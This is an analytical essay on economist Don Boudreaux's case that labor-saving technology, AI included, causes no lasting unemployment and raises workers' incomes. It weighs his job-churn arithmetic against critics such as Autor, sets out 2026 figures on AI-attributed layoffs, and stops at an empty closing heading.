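# Don Boudreaux's case that automation makes workers richer

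## Who Boudreaux is and what he argues

Donald J. Boudreaux (born 1958) is an American economist who argues that labor-saving technology, from the lever to artificial intelligence, causes no lasting mass unemployment and makes workers richer. He teaches at George Mason University in Fairfax, Virginia, where he chaired the economics department from 2001 to 2009. He also holds a chair in the study of free-market capitalism at the university's Mercatus Center, a research center that favors market-based policy. He previously taught at Clemson University and ran the Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market publisher and teaching group.

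Boudreaux works in the Austrian school of economics, which explains an economy through the choices of individuals and treats prices as signals that carry knowledge no planner could collect. His blog, Cafe Hayek, is named after Friedrich Hayek, the school's best-known modern figure. This background helps explain why his letters on AI don't list the jobs that AI will create. He thinks nobody can foresee what entrepreneurs will try next, but he argues that people will have reasons to create jobs, whatever the jobs turn out to be.

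Most of the case sits in short letters to newspapers, which he posts on the blog. Often he picks a writer who already agrees with him and supplies one more reason. When the journalist Ronald Bailey surveyed the grounds for expecting no mass unemployment from automation, Boudreaux replied in *How Much Automation Is there in Chad?* (2017) that Bailey had left one out: firms have little incentive to automate where wages are low. He answers readers too. In *R.I.* (2018) he told one that an essay by the physicist Stephen Hawking had not made him expect ever-rising joblessness. A letter of two hundred words has room for about one reason, so a reader has to assemble the whole argument from pieces. The main ones are these:

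- July 2017: in a letter to the *Washington Post*, Boudreaux (2017) argues that robots free workers and materials for other uses.
- March 2018: in a *New York Times* column, *Trade Is Not a Job Killer* (2018), he sets the jobs lost to imports beside the far larger routine turnover of jobs.
- December 2019: in an e-mail to a student, *I'm Still Not the Least Worried About AI Causing Lasting Unemployment* (2019), he gives three reasons for his calm.
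- August 2024: writing to the *Wall Street Journal*, Boudreaux (2024) denies that economic change now destroys jobs unusually fast.
- August 2025: in *If ONLY An Earthly Heaven Were On the Horizon* (2025), also to the *Journal*, he answers a reader who fears that AI will leave people without the income to buy what it makes.
- October 2025: in *Let's Worry About Heaven On Earth When That Prospect Is Closer* (2025), to the *Post*, he argues that jobs will exist as long as people have unmet wants.
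- February 2026: in *Unfortunately, AI Won't Cause Massive "Unemployment"*, to the *Journal*, he repeats the point about wants against new predictions of mass joblessness.

Phil Gramm, a former US senator and economist, made a related argument that spring in a talk that presented AI as a force for economic good, as Student Life reported in *Phil Gramm draws parallels between the Industrial Revolution and the AI boom* (2026). He built the talk around *The Triumph of Economic Freedom*, a book he wrote with Boudreaux, though the remarks on AI were Gramm's own.

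### The ideas behind the argument

Technological unemployment means lasting joblessness that arises when machines do work people used to do for pay. A bank teller who loses a job to an app and finds another four months later doesn't count. Boudreaux has never denied that people lose jobs this way, but he denies that the number of jobless people keeps growing as a result. Some economists still take that possibility seriously. Wang and Wong (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, model an economy in which AI learns from workers, makes them more productive, and displaces them if they and their employers fail to agree on new terms. Fitted to US data, the model yields a threefold gain in productivity and a 23 percent fall in employment, with half of that fall occurring within five years. The same model also has a long-run outcome in which AI improves without limit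 and employment grows, so it doesn't settle what will happen, but it does show that a huge rise in output and a large loss of jobs can occur together.

People who fear machines often commit what economists call the lump-of-labor fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to be done. Suppose ten clerks process a town's invoices, and a new program lets four of them do it all. People in the town could want other work from the remaining six. Someone who commits the fallacy overlooks this and concludes that six people's worth of work has vanished for good.

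Boudreaux disputes this belief by asking why, if robots threaten jobs because they are becoming more like people, people themselves have not had that effect. In an April 2017 letter on Cafe Hayek, he pointed out that the American workforce had grown from 62 million in 1950 to 160 million, an increase of nearly 160 percent. FEE republished the letter as *Robots Substitute for Jobs, Not Human Creativity* (2017), under a line noting that labor force participation was 3.8 percent higher than in 1950. In the December 2019 e-mail, he generalized the comparison, saying that each new worker is economically like one robot with all the dexterity and intelligence of a human being.

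The growth of the workforce refutes the idea that there is a fixed amount of work, but it is weaker evidence about robots. The extra 98 million workers also ate, rented apartments and had their hair cut, so they made work for one another. Robots don't buy things, so the spending that creates the next job has to come from their owners or from customers who now pay lower prices. We also can't tell from the number of jobs what those jobs pay.

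Joseph Schumpeter, an Austrian-born economist of the early twentieth century, used the term "creative destruction" for growth in which new products and methods displace old firms and jobs. On this view, growth happens through that displacement, so an economy that forbade it would also forgo the new products. In a September 2025 post, Boudreaux (DBx 2025) endorsed a 1987 passage that credits Schumpeter's process with improving everyone's living standard, then compared the America of 1987 with that of 2025. Over that period, the share of workers in manufacturing fell from 17 to 8 percent, while industrial output rose 79 percent and unemployment fell from 6.2 to 4.2 percent. Boudreaux wrote that anyone sent back to 1987 would feel poor, with no smartphones, almost no e-mail, and bad coffee.

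That is decent evidence that a country can halve the share of its jobs that are in factories without ending up with higher unemployment, though the unemployment rate omits anyone who has stopped looking for work. It is weaker evidence about pay, because Boudreaux compares what people could buy in the two years but gives no wage figures.

A classic version of the reasoning comes from Frédéric Bastiat, a French economist and pamphleteer, in his 1850 essay *What Is Seen and What Is Not Seen*. Bastiat contrasts an event's visible effects with the effects that one has to work out. In his chapter on machines, a man who pays two workers a franc each devises an arrangement of ropes and weights that lets one worker do the whole job, so he dismisses the other. Everybody sees the dismissed worker, but nobody sees that the man still has the franc he saved and will use it to hire someone for something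 else.

Before the invention in Bastiat's example, two francs bought two workers' labor and one finished job. Afterwards, two francs still buy two workers' labor, but the inventor gets the finished job plus whatever the second worker makes. Employment and total wages have not changed. The extra product goes first to the inventor, and workers share in it as consumers once rivals copy the ropes and competition forces the price down. So even here, the saved franc keeps people in work, but making them richer also requires competition.

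American farming illustrates the scale of the contrast between the seen and the unseen. A Hoover Institution essay that draws on Bastiat's insight reports that agriculture employed 11.1 million people out of a labor force of 27.6 million in 1900, and 3.4 million out of 99.3 million in 1980, a fall from 40 percent to about 3 percent. People could easily see the farmhands leaving, but many of the factories that would employ them did not yet exist. *AI Won't Kill Work, It Will Reinvent It*, published on the free-market economics website Econlib, applies "seen" and "unseen" directly to AI and criticizes news stories for dwelling on the destruction and missing what comes next.

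Like Bastiat, Boudreaux looks past the dismissed worker to what the saving makes possible when he argues about robots and AI. In July 2017 he went further, arguing that the economy would grow even if firms burned their extra profits instead of spending them, because the freed worker would still be available to hire.

### Trade, tastes and technology as one kind of event

Boudreaux treats jobs lost to imports, to machines and to changes in consumer taste as the same kind of loss. His 2018 column discusses Chinese imports, then people who give up cigarettes and buy exercise gear, then stenographers replaced by personal computers. He argues that in every case, consumers who spend less on one thing spend or invest more elsewhere, which creates jobs there.

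Boudreaux also makes this argument in an article for Econlib. If Americans have fewer babies, diaper makers lose jobs. The polio vaccine eliminated jobs in factories that made wheelchairs, leg braces and crutches. Hardly anyone would call the vaccine a policy with winners and losers, and Boudreaux thinks that, to be consistent, people shouldn't describe imports that way either. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that campaigns against regulation, said in *Deregulate to Speed Recovery from 'Creative Destruction' of Trade and Innovation* that his most important point was that such losses are creative destruction, whatever their cause.

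Boudreaux can apply his arguments about trade to AI because he treats these job losses as alike. If they are, a long record of people finding new work after one kind of change is evidence about the others, and his comparison of trade losses with total layoffs can also offer reassurance about machines. In the 2018 column, he also warned that a public that learns to resent imports may come to resent new technology.

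For the worker on the day of the layoff, losing a job to automation is exactly like losing one to a change in consumer spending. The comparison is weaker on where the money goes next. A smoker who switches to dumbbells moves spending from one group of workers to another, but a company that replaces clerks with software may move it from clerks to a data center that employs very few people. Boudreaux would say that the data center's owners and the company's customers also have wants and will pay somebody to meet them. That may be right, but it is a separate argument about wants and what machines cannot do, and the diaper example does not include it.

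In the Econlib article, Boudreaux also distinguishes losses from costs in a way that makes his conclusions easier to reach. He says a worker truly loses from trade only if her whole life would have gone better in a country that had never traded with foreigners. By that test almost nobody loses. He considers a job lost to imports a cost of belonging to a rich economy, much as his monthly mortgage payment is a cost of owning a house, and he treats jobs lost to labor-saving technology the same way. He concedes that a worker might have been better off if the particular imports that destroyed her job had stayed out. But that is usually what the worker wants to know, and particular imports are what a government makes decisions about when it sets a tariff. Applied to AI, his test compares life in a technologically advanced society with life in one that never advanced. A translator who has lost her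 clients to a chatbot may accept that comparison and still be poorer than she would have been without the chatbot.

### The case in steps

Put together, the pieces make an argument with five premises and two conclusions. The numbering is an assembly from his letters and columns.

1. Market economies destroy and create jobs all the time, and technology is one cause among several.
2. A labor-saving method lets a firm produce the same output with fewer workers, which cuts costs and frees those workers for other uses.
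3. Human wants never run out, so there is always something further that people would pay for.
4. Where people are free to bargain and to start businesses, entrepreneurs will hire the freed workers to meet some of those wants.
5. Therefore labor-saving technology, AI included, causes no lasting mass unemployment. This is the employment claim.
6. The freed workers' new output comes on top of the old, and competition passes the savings on as lower prices.
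7. Therefore labor-saving technology raises the real incomes of workers in general. This is the enrichment claim.

The fourth step includes a condition about freedom that is easy to miss. Boudreaux set a similar one in July 2017, when he wrote that his conclusion held as long as the price system worked with reasonable freedom. Such a condition makes the employment claim hard to test, because a defender can always blame regulation for lasting joblessness. The Competitive Enterprise Institute came close to doing this when it wrote, in a post on creative destruction, that policies that deter innovation will produce some structural unemployment of their own.

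Boudreaux often makes the two claims together. In *Robots Are Nothing New* (2016) he wrote that robots do not threaten long-term employment and also "make our lives easier and more prosperous". But workers can stay employed without getting richer. Suppose a worker earns $1,000 a week and spends it all. Automation eliminates her job and also lowers the prices she pays by 10 percent, so the goods she used to buy now cost $900. If her next job pays $950, her real income, meaning what her pay can buy, rises by about 6 percent. If it pays $800, her real income falls by 11 percent. The employment claim holds in both cases, but the enrichment claim is about workers in general and fails if most of them end up with lower real incomes.

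Boudreaux has also offered some separate support for the claim that automation makes workers richer. In 2013 he and Mark Perry disputed the belief that the American middle class had stagnated since the 1970s, and in 2014 he and Liya Palagashvili argued that pay had kept up with productivity. In a July 2017 post on Cafe Hayek, he quoted McCloskey's argument that workers gain either through better jobs at higher wages alongside the robots or through jobs elsewhere at pay that buys more because robots have made goods cheap.

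Boudreaux also makes an argument from wages, which he credits to the economist George Selgin and uses in the letter about Chad and again in 2019. Firms look for labor-saving methods when labor gets expensive, and labor gets expensive when workers have good alternatives, so a wave of automation is a symptom of workers' prosperity. This is true in some cases. Suppose a clerk costs $30 an hour and software that does the same work costs $40. If the clerk's wage rises to $45, the firm buys the software, and the purchase reflects how well clerks are doing. But if the wage stays at $30 and the price of the software drops to $5, the firm also automates, even though clerks had not become better off. Boudreaux allows in the Chad letter that some advances in automation may be serendipitous. How much that exception matters depends on whether AI spreads because labor has become more expensive or because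 computing has become cheaper.

In his three AI letters of 2025 and 2026, Boudreaux defends the employment claim, saying that people will keep needing other people's labor as long as they want things that machines cannot fully provide. He does not say in these letters what that labor will pay.

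## Job churn: what the layoff figures show

Boudreaux uses official statistics most heavily to support his premise that market economies constantly destroy and create jobs. His main source is the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), in which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics asks employers each month how many people they hired and how many left. In *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026), the Bureau calls all departures separations. These include quits, layoffs and discharges, and a small remainder of retirements, deaths, disabilities and transfers. Layoffs and discharges are the separations that employers initiate.

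### Forty-one days

In his 2018 column, Boudreaux put layoffs and discharges at about 1.75 million a month, excluding recession months. That makes 21 million a year, or about 57,500 a day. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson had estimated that trade with China destroyed 2.4 million American jobs from 1999 through 2011, a loss that economists call the China shock. At that daily rate, Boudreaux wrote, the economy eliminates as many jobs every 41 days as the China shock did in 13 years. He did the same calculation for the million lost jobs that the trade critic Lori Wallach blamed on the North American Free Trade Agreement over 20 years, and got 18 days.

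Boudreaux gave the figures for January 2018 as an example of a typical month. Employers laid off or dismissed 1.8 million people, and another 3.3 million quit. Retirements and other departures brought total separations to 5.4 million. Employers hired 5.6 million people that month.

Earlier that March, in *Trade Job 'Destruction' in Perspective for the United States* (2018), Boudreaux had made the comparison using figures that favored the other side. He assumed that trade had destroyed 40 million jobs over 24 years, an inflated number he called wildly unrealistic, and compared it with the 224.4 million layoffs in only eleven years, 2007 through 2017. The jobs lost to trade still equaled only about a sixth of those layoffs.

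The arithmetic itself is correct. At 1.75 million a month, employers made about 273 million layoffs over the 13 years of the China shock, and the 2.4 million job losses attributed to the shock are less than one percent of that. In *On the So-called "China Shock"* (2018), Boudreaux asked why Americans would calmly accept the forces behind 99 percent of job destruction but be tormented by the force behind the other one percent.

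### Gross and net losses

Autor's answer to the column came out the same day. Jared Bernstein, an economist who later chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, had asked Autor to respond and published his answer in *When it comes to trade-induced job loss, "don't worry, be happy!"*, a post that the United Steelworkers union republished. Autor said that Boudreaux had failed to distinguish gross job losses from net ones. The 21 million is a gross figure, which counts every job lost, while the 2.4 million is a net figure, which subtracts the jobs gained over the same period.

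Autor then applied Boudreaux's method to the Great Recession. The United States lost fewer than 4 million jobs in the first year of that slump and no more than another 2 million in the second. By that method, the first year's losses equaled about three months of ordinary layoffs and the second year's about one month, and Autor wrote, "It's remarkable that we even noticed!"

He agreed that large gross flows are normal in a labor market and need not reduce employment. He thought the China shock was different because the losses were net and fell in one place. The 2.4 million jobs lost were 14 percent of the 17.3 million in manufacturing. They disappeared within a few years, and many of the people who had held them left the labor force. He considered 2.4 million a conservative estimate of the jobs lost to trade. Manufacturing lost a total of 3.5 million jobs between 1999 and 2007, and another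 1.9 million by 2010.

Bernstein added that by this measure almost any job loss, whatever its cause, would look insignificant, and that Boudreaux had ignored the damage to whole communities. Kevin Drum, in Mother Jones' *George Mason Economics Department Embarrasses Itself*, compared the column to dismissing a few degrees of climate change because the temperature moves 20 or 30 degrees every day. The comparison is a good one because warming, unlike the daily swing, doesn't reverse itself by the next day.

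Autor is right about the arithmetic, and Boudreaux's own later figures show how much it matters. In *On Krein on Autor, et al* (2019), Boudreaux reported that nonfarm jobs rose from 127.7 million in January 1999 to 132.9 million in December 2011. Hundreds of millions of hires and departures thus left a net gain of 5.2 million jobs. If Autor and his colleagues are right, the gain would have been 7.6 million without the China shock. The shock would then have removed nearly a third of the job growth that would otherwise have occurred, or 1.8 percent of all jobs in 2011. Either comparison is a better measure of the effect on employment than 41 days.

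Boudreaux gave better replies elsewhere than in the column. In *I Stand By My Point That International Trade Is No Net Destroyer* (2018), he accepted that the industries and regions most exposed to Chinese imports had lost jobs on net, but he objected to turning those losses into a national total. Americans who pay less for imported goods can spend the savings on things made elsewhere in the country. Foreigners who earn dollars spend them on American exports or invest them in American firms. The resulting jobs may be far from the factories that closed, so a study of the exposed places and industries can easily miss them. He quoted a passage in which Autor and his co-authors said their industry estimates left out reallocation and aggregate demand effects, which are roughly the effects he had in mind.

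Some evidence supports Boudreaux. Robert Feenstra and co-authors found that Chinese imports eliminated about 3.5 million manufacturing jobs from 1991 to 2007 while exports added about 3.3 million, according to BloombergQuint's *You Can't Be Pro-Jobs Without Being Pro-Trade*. If that is right, trade caused little net job loss for the country as a whole. But this defense relies entirely on net figures. It would be just as strong if monthly layoffs were a tenth of what they are, so the 41-day figure adds nothing to it.

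His argument from size is weaker. He divided 2.4 million by 156 months, got 15,385 jobs a month, and doubted that anyone could detect such a small effect when 1.75 million jobs disappear every month from all causes. But researchers who compare exposed places with less exposed ones don't have to find 15,385 jobs in that total, because churn common to both cancels out. They do have to account for other things that hit the exposed places harder, which may include the Great Recession. Boudreaux was right to point out that it fell within the study's years.

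He also asked his critics why jobs lost to trade would cause a lasting national loss when the far more numerous jobs lost to innovation and changing tastes do not. Adam Ozimek, chief economist of the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research organization, outlines an answer in the group's 2026 podcast episode *AI Shock vs the China Shock*. He and his colleagues looked at the 5 percent of the workforce most exposed to Chinese imports, about six million people in 1991. About 60 percent of them had no more than a high school degree, and they clustered in places with few educated residents. The better-educated among them moved or changed industries and did not lose earnings. The lowest-paid third tended to stay in the same area or go into another industry that was just as exposed, and their earnings suffered in the long run. Raleigh and San Jose were among the places that Chinese imports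 hit hardest, but both did fine.

The same number of layoffs can do more harm in one factory town than spread across the country, where they may be barely noticeable amid ordinary job churn. In the town, the shops where the laid-off workers would have looked for their next jobs also lose customers.

The column's gross figures are still the right ones for asking whether jobs lost to imports deserve special treatment, since they show how many people lose jobs for other reasons. Ozimek wouldn't single those jobs out either. He wants a safety net for people who lose their jobs, whether to robots, imports or changes in what customers want. Boudreaux acknowledged in *Prof. David Autor* (2020) that trade destroys particular jobs and that some workers have trouble finding comparable ones.

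### Is job loss speeding up?

By August 2024 the worry had moved from imports to technology. A letter in the *Wall Street Journal* said workers in the heartland now faced an unusually high risk of losing their jobs to technological change. Boudreaux replied by citing *False Alarmism*, a study by Robert Atkinson and John Wu for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favors faster innovation.

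Atkinson and Wu used census data to count the jobs in each occupation from 1850 to 2015. For each decade, they added the jobs gained in growing occupations to the jobs lost in shrinking ones and called the sum occupational churn. In the last 20 years of the period, churn was 38 percent of its level from 1950 to 2000 and 42 percent of its level from 1850 to 2000. As a share of employment, it fell from a peak of over 50 percent between 1850 and 1870 to around 10 percent in the last 15 years.

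Boudreaux wrote that layoffs and discharges averaged 1,930,000 a month from 2001 through 2016 and 1,736,000 a month from 2017 through June 2024, leaving out 2020 through 2022 because of the pandemic. He took this decline as a sign that job churn had slowed further.

But layoffs and occupational churn are different measures, so one can't be used to update the other. Suppose ten typists retire and their firm hires ten programmers. Occupational churn is 20, though the firm laid off nobody. Now suppose a restaurant fires ten waiters and hires ten others the next week. The Bureau counts ten layoffs and discharges, but occupational churn is zero. The restaurant also has as many jobs as before, so a layoff or discharge doesn't always mean a job was destroyed. Occupations can also disappear slowly. Atkinson and Wu count 114,473 elevator operators in 1950 and almost none by 1990, about 70 years after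 the self-service elevator appeared. Much of such a slow decline could happen through retirement.

The two averages aren't quite comparable either, because the first includes the Great Recession, when monthly layoffs reached 2.57 million, and the second leaves out the pandemic. In 2018, Boudreaux calculated an average without recession months and got about 1.75 million, which is barely higher than the second average of 1,736,000. The years don't match exactly, and the workforce has grown, so layoffs probably did fall as a share of jobs. Still, most of the drop he reported seems to come from including the Great Recession but excluding the pandemic.

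A separate Bureau series comes closer to what Boudreaux needed. It compares the jobs lost at private workplaces that shrank or closed with the jobs gained at those that grew or opened. Newsroom America's *Gross Job Gains Hit 7.4 Million in First Quarter 2026, BLS Reports* (2026) gives 7.4 million gained and 7.3 million lost in that quarter. The losses exceed layoffs, which were about 4.8 million a quarter at the late 2026 rate, because a workplace also shrinks when people quit and nobody replaces them. At this pace, the 2.4 million jobs lost in the China shock would equal about 30 days of ordinary losses instead of 41. This makes Boudreaux's comparison look even stronger, but it doesn't answer Autor's objection.

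In November 2025, ITIF plotted these gross losses as a share of employment over about 30 years and found a steady decline, apart from the pandemic. It presented the chart as evidence about occupational churn, the same slip Boudreaux made. Still, American jobs had not been disappearing at a faster rate, at least up to 2024, when the data ended, and this supports his answer to the *Journal* reader.

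### When low churn is bad news

That may not be reassuring. In *Labor Market Fluidity and Economic Performance*, the economists Steven Davis and John Haltiwanger report that hires and separations together equaled 33.5 percent of employment in a typical quarter of 1999 but only 24.1 percent by 2010. The movement of jobs between workplaces also slowed, in every state and across industries. An aging workforce and a shift toward older, larger employers explain only part of the decline.

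Davis and Haltiwanger allow that some of the decline may be harmless or even welcome, but they worry about its effects on productivity, wages and, above all, employment. People out of work need openings to get back in, and a labor market with less movement has fewer of them. Comparing states over time, Davis and Haltiwanger estimated that when hires and separations fall by one percentage point of employment, the employment rate of men who did not finish high school falls by about 0.77 points, and that of such men under 25 falls by 1.43 points. To separate cause from effect, they used influences such as the share of young people in a state, and assumed that these affect employment only through churn. That assumption could be wrong, so the exact sizes are somewhat uncertain.

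Boudreaux was reassured in 2018 by how large job churn was, and in 2024 by the fact that it was shrinking. These views are compatible because the first concerned the share of job losses due to trade and the second concerned whether losses had sped up. But he also wrote in the 2018 column that the changes behind job churn fuel Americans' high standard of living. If so, less churn should worry him, more for his claim that automation makes workers richer than for his claim about employment. He quoted Atkinson and Wu's figures but left out their conclusion that too little churn, and the slow productivity growth that goes with it, is the biggest economic challenge facing advanced economies.

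Layoff figures also miss job losses that come about through hiring. Take January 2018 again, keep every separation as it was, and let hires drop from 5.6 million to 5.1 million:

| Millions of people | January 2018 | Same month, fewer hires | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hires | 5.6 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Separations | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| Layoffs and discharges (part of separations) | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
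| Net change | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.2 |

A gain of 200,000 jobs becomes a loss of 300,000, and the layoff count doesn't move.

The last column comes from the latest JOLTS release, as webindia123 reported it in *US job openings remain largely unchanged at 7.7 million in October* (2026). Layoffs were down 324,000 from a year earlier, and quits were up 320,000. Employers laid off 1 percent of workers in the month, a rate near its historic low, and hired at a rate of 3.4 percent, according to Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Payroll employment increased by 885,000 from October 2025 to October 2026* gives the net gain for the year, which averages about 74,000 jobs a month. Employers hire more than five million people a month, so a small change in hiring determines whether employment rises or falls. Payrolls fell by 6,000 in November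 2026, though new claims for unemployment benefits were at a record low early in the month.

### The same arithmetic for AI

Boudreaux's calculation can also be applied to AI, though the sums here are not his. In *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported for Fortune that Goldman Sachs economists had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. That three-and-a-half-year total equals 3.6 days of ordinary layoffs at 57,500 a day, or just under four days at the slightly lower rate of October 2026. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted a record 38,579 announced cuts blamed on AI in May 2026, equal to about 18 hours of ordinary layoffs. By October its monthly count had dropped to 1,265.

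These figures show that announced AI layoffs have been a tiny share of American job losses. A worker dismissed in 2026 very probably lost her job for some other reason, even if headlines about a single company's cuts suggest a wave of AI layoffs.

Goldman counted only cuts where a company announced layoffs and named AI as the reason, so its total doesn't measure how many fewer jobs there are because of AI. It leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, and it may include cuts that AI did not cause directly. Andy Challenger, of the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, observed that companies were moving the money for some roles into AI whether or not AI was doing the work.

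Goldman also estimated that, as of June 2026, the net effect of AI was to reduce employment by about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects. That equals only 0.7 percent of the 1.6 million monthly layoffs. But net job growth was 74,000 a month, so if nothing offset the loss, AI reduced growth by about an eighth. Data center construction did offset the loss. Goldman put construction jobs tied to data centers 319,000 above their normal trend since 2022, though that work ends when the buildings are finished.

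Alex Tabarrok, Boudreaux's colleague at George Mason, applies the churn argument to AI. In Lichtenberg's *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says* (2026), he said that about 5 million jobs are created and 4.8 million destroyed in the United States each month, and that AI will be one more change of this kind. His figures look like the monthly counts of hires and separations. Most separations are quits, and quitting for a better job doesn't destroy the old one.

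*The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports an October 2026 estimate by the Goldman economist Joseph Briggs that AI could displace up to 9 percent of workers during the transition. Employers lay off about 1 percent of workers every month, so 9 percent equals about nine months of ordinary layoffs. Bernstein could fairly object that a measure that makes displacing one worker in eleven look routine would make any job loss look routine. But the comparison still shows how much the pace of displacement matters. Spread evenly over ten years, those displacements would raise the monthly layoff rate from 1 percent to less than 1.1 percent, and a labor market that was hiring normally could probably absorb them. Over two years, they would raise it to nearly 1.4 percent.

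Briggs expects something closer to the second pattern. He found that automation does limited damage to employment while the economy is healthy and much more in slowdowns. Routine work, such as clerical work or machine operation, lost some of its share of American jobs in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and never regained it. Goldman's forecasters expect the current market, with little hiring and little firing, to last about another year before AI displacement begins to matter more. If they are right, low layoffs in a year of growth are weak evidence of what will happen in the next recession.

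It also matters whom AI displaces. Ozimek thinks that economists who failed to foresee the damage from the China shock may now be too gloomy about AI, because the people who failed to recover then were mostly the least educated, in places with few educated neighbors. The jobs that seem most exposed to AI are white-collar ones, and openings in two such fields rose in October 2026, by 162,000 in finance and insurance and 108,000 in professional and business services. But educated workers got through the China shock by moving to industries that Chinese imports did not affect, and AI may affect many of the fields an accountant or a programmer would move to. In an early sign of difficulty, people who lose AI-exposed jobs take about five weeks longer to find work, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, and those aged 35 and over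 fare worst. Layoff counts do not measure how long these workers spend looking.

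## How labor-saving technology could raise incomes and free workers

Boudreaux argues that automation lowers costs and prices, which makes workers richer and helps those who lose their jobs find new ones. A machine lets a firm make the same product with less labor, so each unit costs less. Rival firms buy the machine too, and competition among them lowers the price. Customers can then buy everything they bought before and still have money left. They spend it on other things, and the firms that sell those things need workers, including some of those the machine has freed.

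### A shirt and a machine

Suppose a shirt takes an hour to sew, the wage is $20 an hour, and labor is the only cost. The shirt sells for $20. A new machine halves the sewing time and costs $2 per shirt to use, so competition brings the price down to $12. Someone who buys 50 shirts now pays $600 instead of $1,000, a saving of $400.

Sewing those shirts used to take 50 hours and now takes 25. The machines cost $100, which pays for five hours of work making them. If the buyer spends the $400 saved on things that take only labor, that pays for another 20 hours. All 25 freed hours are then worked elsewhere at the old wage, and the buyer has the same 50 shirts plus 20 hours' worth of something else. Workers also gain when they buy shirts, because they can now earn the price of one in 36 minutes instead of an hour.

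| Hours of work | Before the machine | All $400 pays for labor | Half of it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sewing | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Machine-making | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| New work | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Unsold at $20 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The last column shows how this can fail. If half of the $400 goes to landlords and patent holders instead of workers, the remaining $200 buys only ten hours of labor at the old wage, and another ten hours go unsold. The landlords and patent holders will spend their $200, but the people who lost those ten hours have $200 less to spend, so the two changes cancel out unless total spending grows.

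A lower wage would get rid of the surplus. If all wages fell to about $14.30, a shirt would cost about $8.60, the buyer would have more left over, and half of that would be enough to hire the remaining 20 hours. An hour's pay would then buy 1.7 shirts instead of one, but 29 percent less of anything whose price hadn't changed. If other prices stayed the same, a worker who used to spend less than half her pay on shirts could no longer afford what she used to buy. Most people would therefore be poorer, even though everyone would have work.

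The price also has to fall. If one firm controls the machine and keeps charging $20, its owners collect the $400. They may well use it to hire people, but a worker's pay buys no more shirts than before.

Sometimes the freed workers don't have to change trades. If buyers go on spending $1,000 on shirts at $12 each, they get 83 shirts, which take the same 50 hours of sewing and machine-making as before. Economists call a strong version of this effect Jevons' paradox, after the observation that more efficient use of coal led people to burn more of it. The economist Andrew Johnston applies it to AI in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Bottom Rung*, arguing that employers want more human labor when AI makes it more productive. There are some signs of this in jobs that looked vulnerable. In September 2026, The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here* reported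 that the number of paralegals rose about 11 percent between 2023 and 2025, compared with around 2.5 percent for all jobs nationally. But from January 2023, employment fell by about 10 percent among customer-service workers and roughly 15 percent among secretaries and administrative assistants, so cheaper work doesn't always bring in enough new orders to preserve jobs.

### What if firms burned the profits?

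In July 2017, the *Washington Post* columnist Robert Samuelson wrote that fear of robots would be justified if firms kept the savings from automation instead of spending them. Boudreaux replied that the economy would grow even if firms burned the extra profits, because robots free real resources, above all labor. Entrepreneurs can then use these resources for projects that would have cost too much while workers were needed elsewhere. Boudreaux's example is farming, where tractors, fertilizers and better packaging released almost the whole workforce and made new industries possible.

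If one firm owns the machine, keeps the price of a shirt at $20 and burns the $400, the 20 hours of labor still exist, and somebody could hire them. But there is $400 less to hire them with, so wages and prices have to fall until $600 pays for what $1,000 used to. At a wage of $12 an hour, $600 would again pay for 50 hours. Burning the money doesn't destroy any shirts, and if every price adjusts, the remaining dollars buy more.

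Boudreaux's argument therefore depends heavily on his condition that the price system works with reasonable freedom. Wages and prices don't fall that smoothly, and debts in dollars don't fall at all. If wages and prices stay where they are, the 20 hours remain idle.

The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning Washington think tank, illustrates the problem with the example of a hotel that has rooms and staff for 50 parties. If only 45 parties book, the hotel doesn't need five of the rooms or the people who clean them. If the same thing happens across the economy, unemployment rises. So total spending has to keep up with what the economy can produce. The institute argues that governments and central banks can make sure it does.

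The institute reaches nearly the same conclusion as Boudreaux about machines. In the five recessions before the pandemic, growth in actual output fell by an average of 4.6 percentage points, while growth in potential output, or what the economy could produce, fell by only 0.4. A burst of technology would have made potential output grow faster, so these slumps came from a collapse in spending. The institute credits government spending with bringing unemployment down from 6.7 percent in December 2020 to below 4 percent a year later. That record supports Boudreaux's claim about employment but undercuts his incinerator example, because burned profits are the kind of lost spending that causes a recession.

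### Do firms automate because labor is scarce?

In an e-mail that Boudreaux posted in Cafe Hayek's *The Economic Logic of Robots* (2016), George Selgin argued that firms automate because labor has become scarce and therefore expensive. He was aghast at economists who wrote as if technology developed regardless of which resources were scarce. He thought that when robots and unemployment do arrive together, minimum wages and similar rules cause both. Boudreaux added that inventors' time is scarce too, so they direct it at the jobs where labor has become expensive.

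Firms do respond to wages in this way. *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares similar manufacturers on either side of state borders, using records from 1992 to 2021. A 10 percent increase in the minimum wage raised robot adoption by roughly 8 percent relative to the average. But those factories bought robots because a law had changed, so their purchases don't show that workers had better offers elsewhere. Selgin's e-mail allows for that, while Boudreaux's 2019 version is limited to wages that rise "in markets".

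The inference also fails when the machine gets cheaper, as with the clerk whose employer bought software after its price dropped. Generative AI looks more like that case. In 2019 no employer could buy a chatbot that drafts a passable contract, however much lawyers cost, but almost any employer could buy one a few years later.

Kling, an economist who answered Selgin on his own blog, thought the argument would be compelling if a surplus of workers made wages fall dramatically, because at a low enough wage workers cost less than robots. The $2 machine saves half an hour of sewing per shirt, so hand sewing is cheaper only if the wage drops below $4 an hour. Kling didn't expect wages to fall far enough. He thought people would stop working instead, and that the statistics would count them as unemployed or out of the labor force. Selgin's point therefore gives workers very little protection once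 machines are cheap. The claim that automation makes people richer can hold whether or not wages rose first, so Selgin's point neither contradicts it nor adds much support.

### Pay since the 1970s
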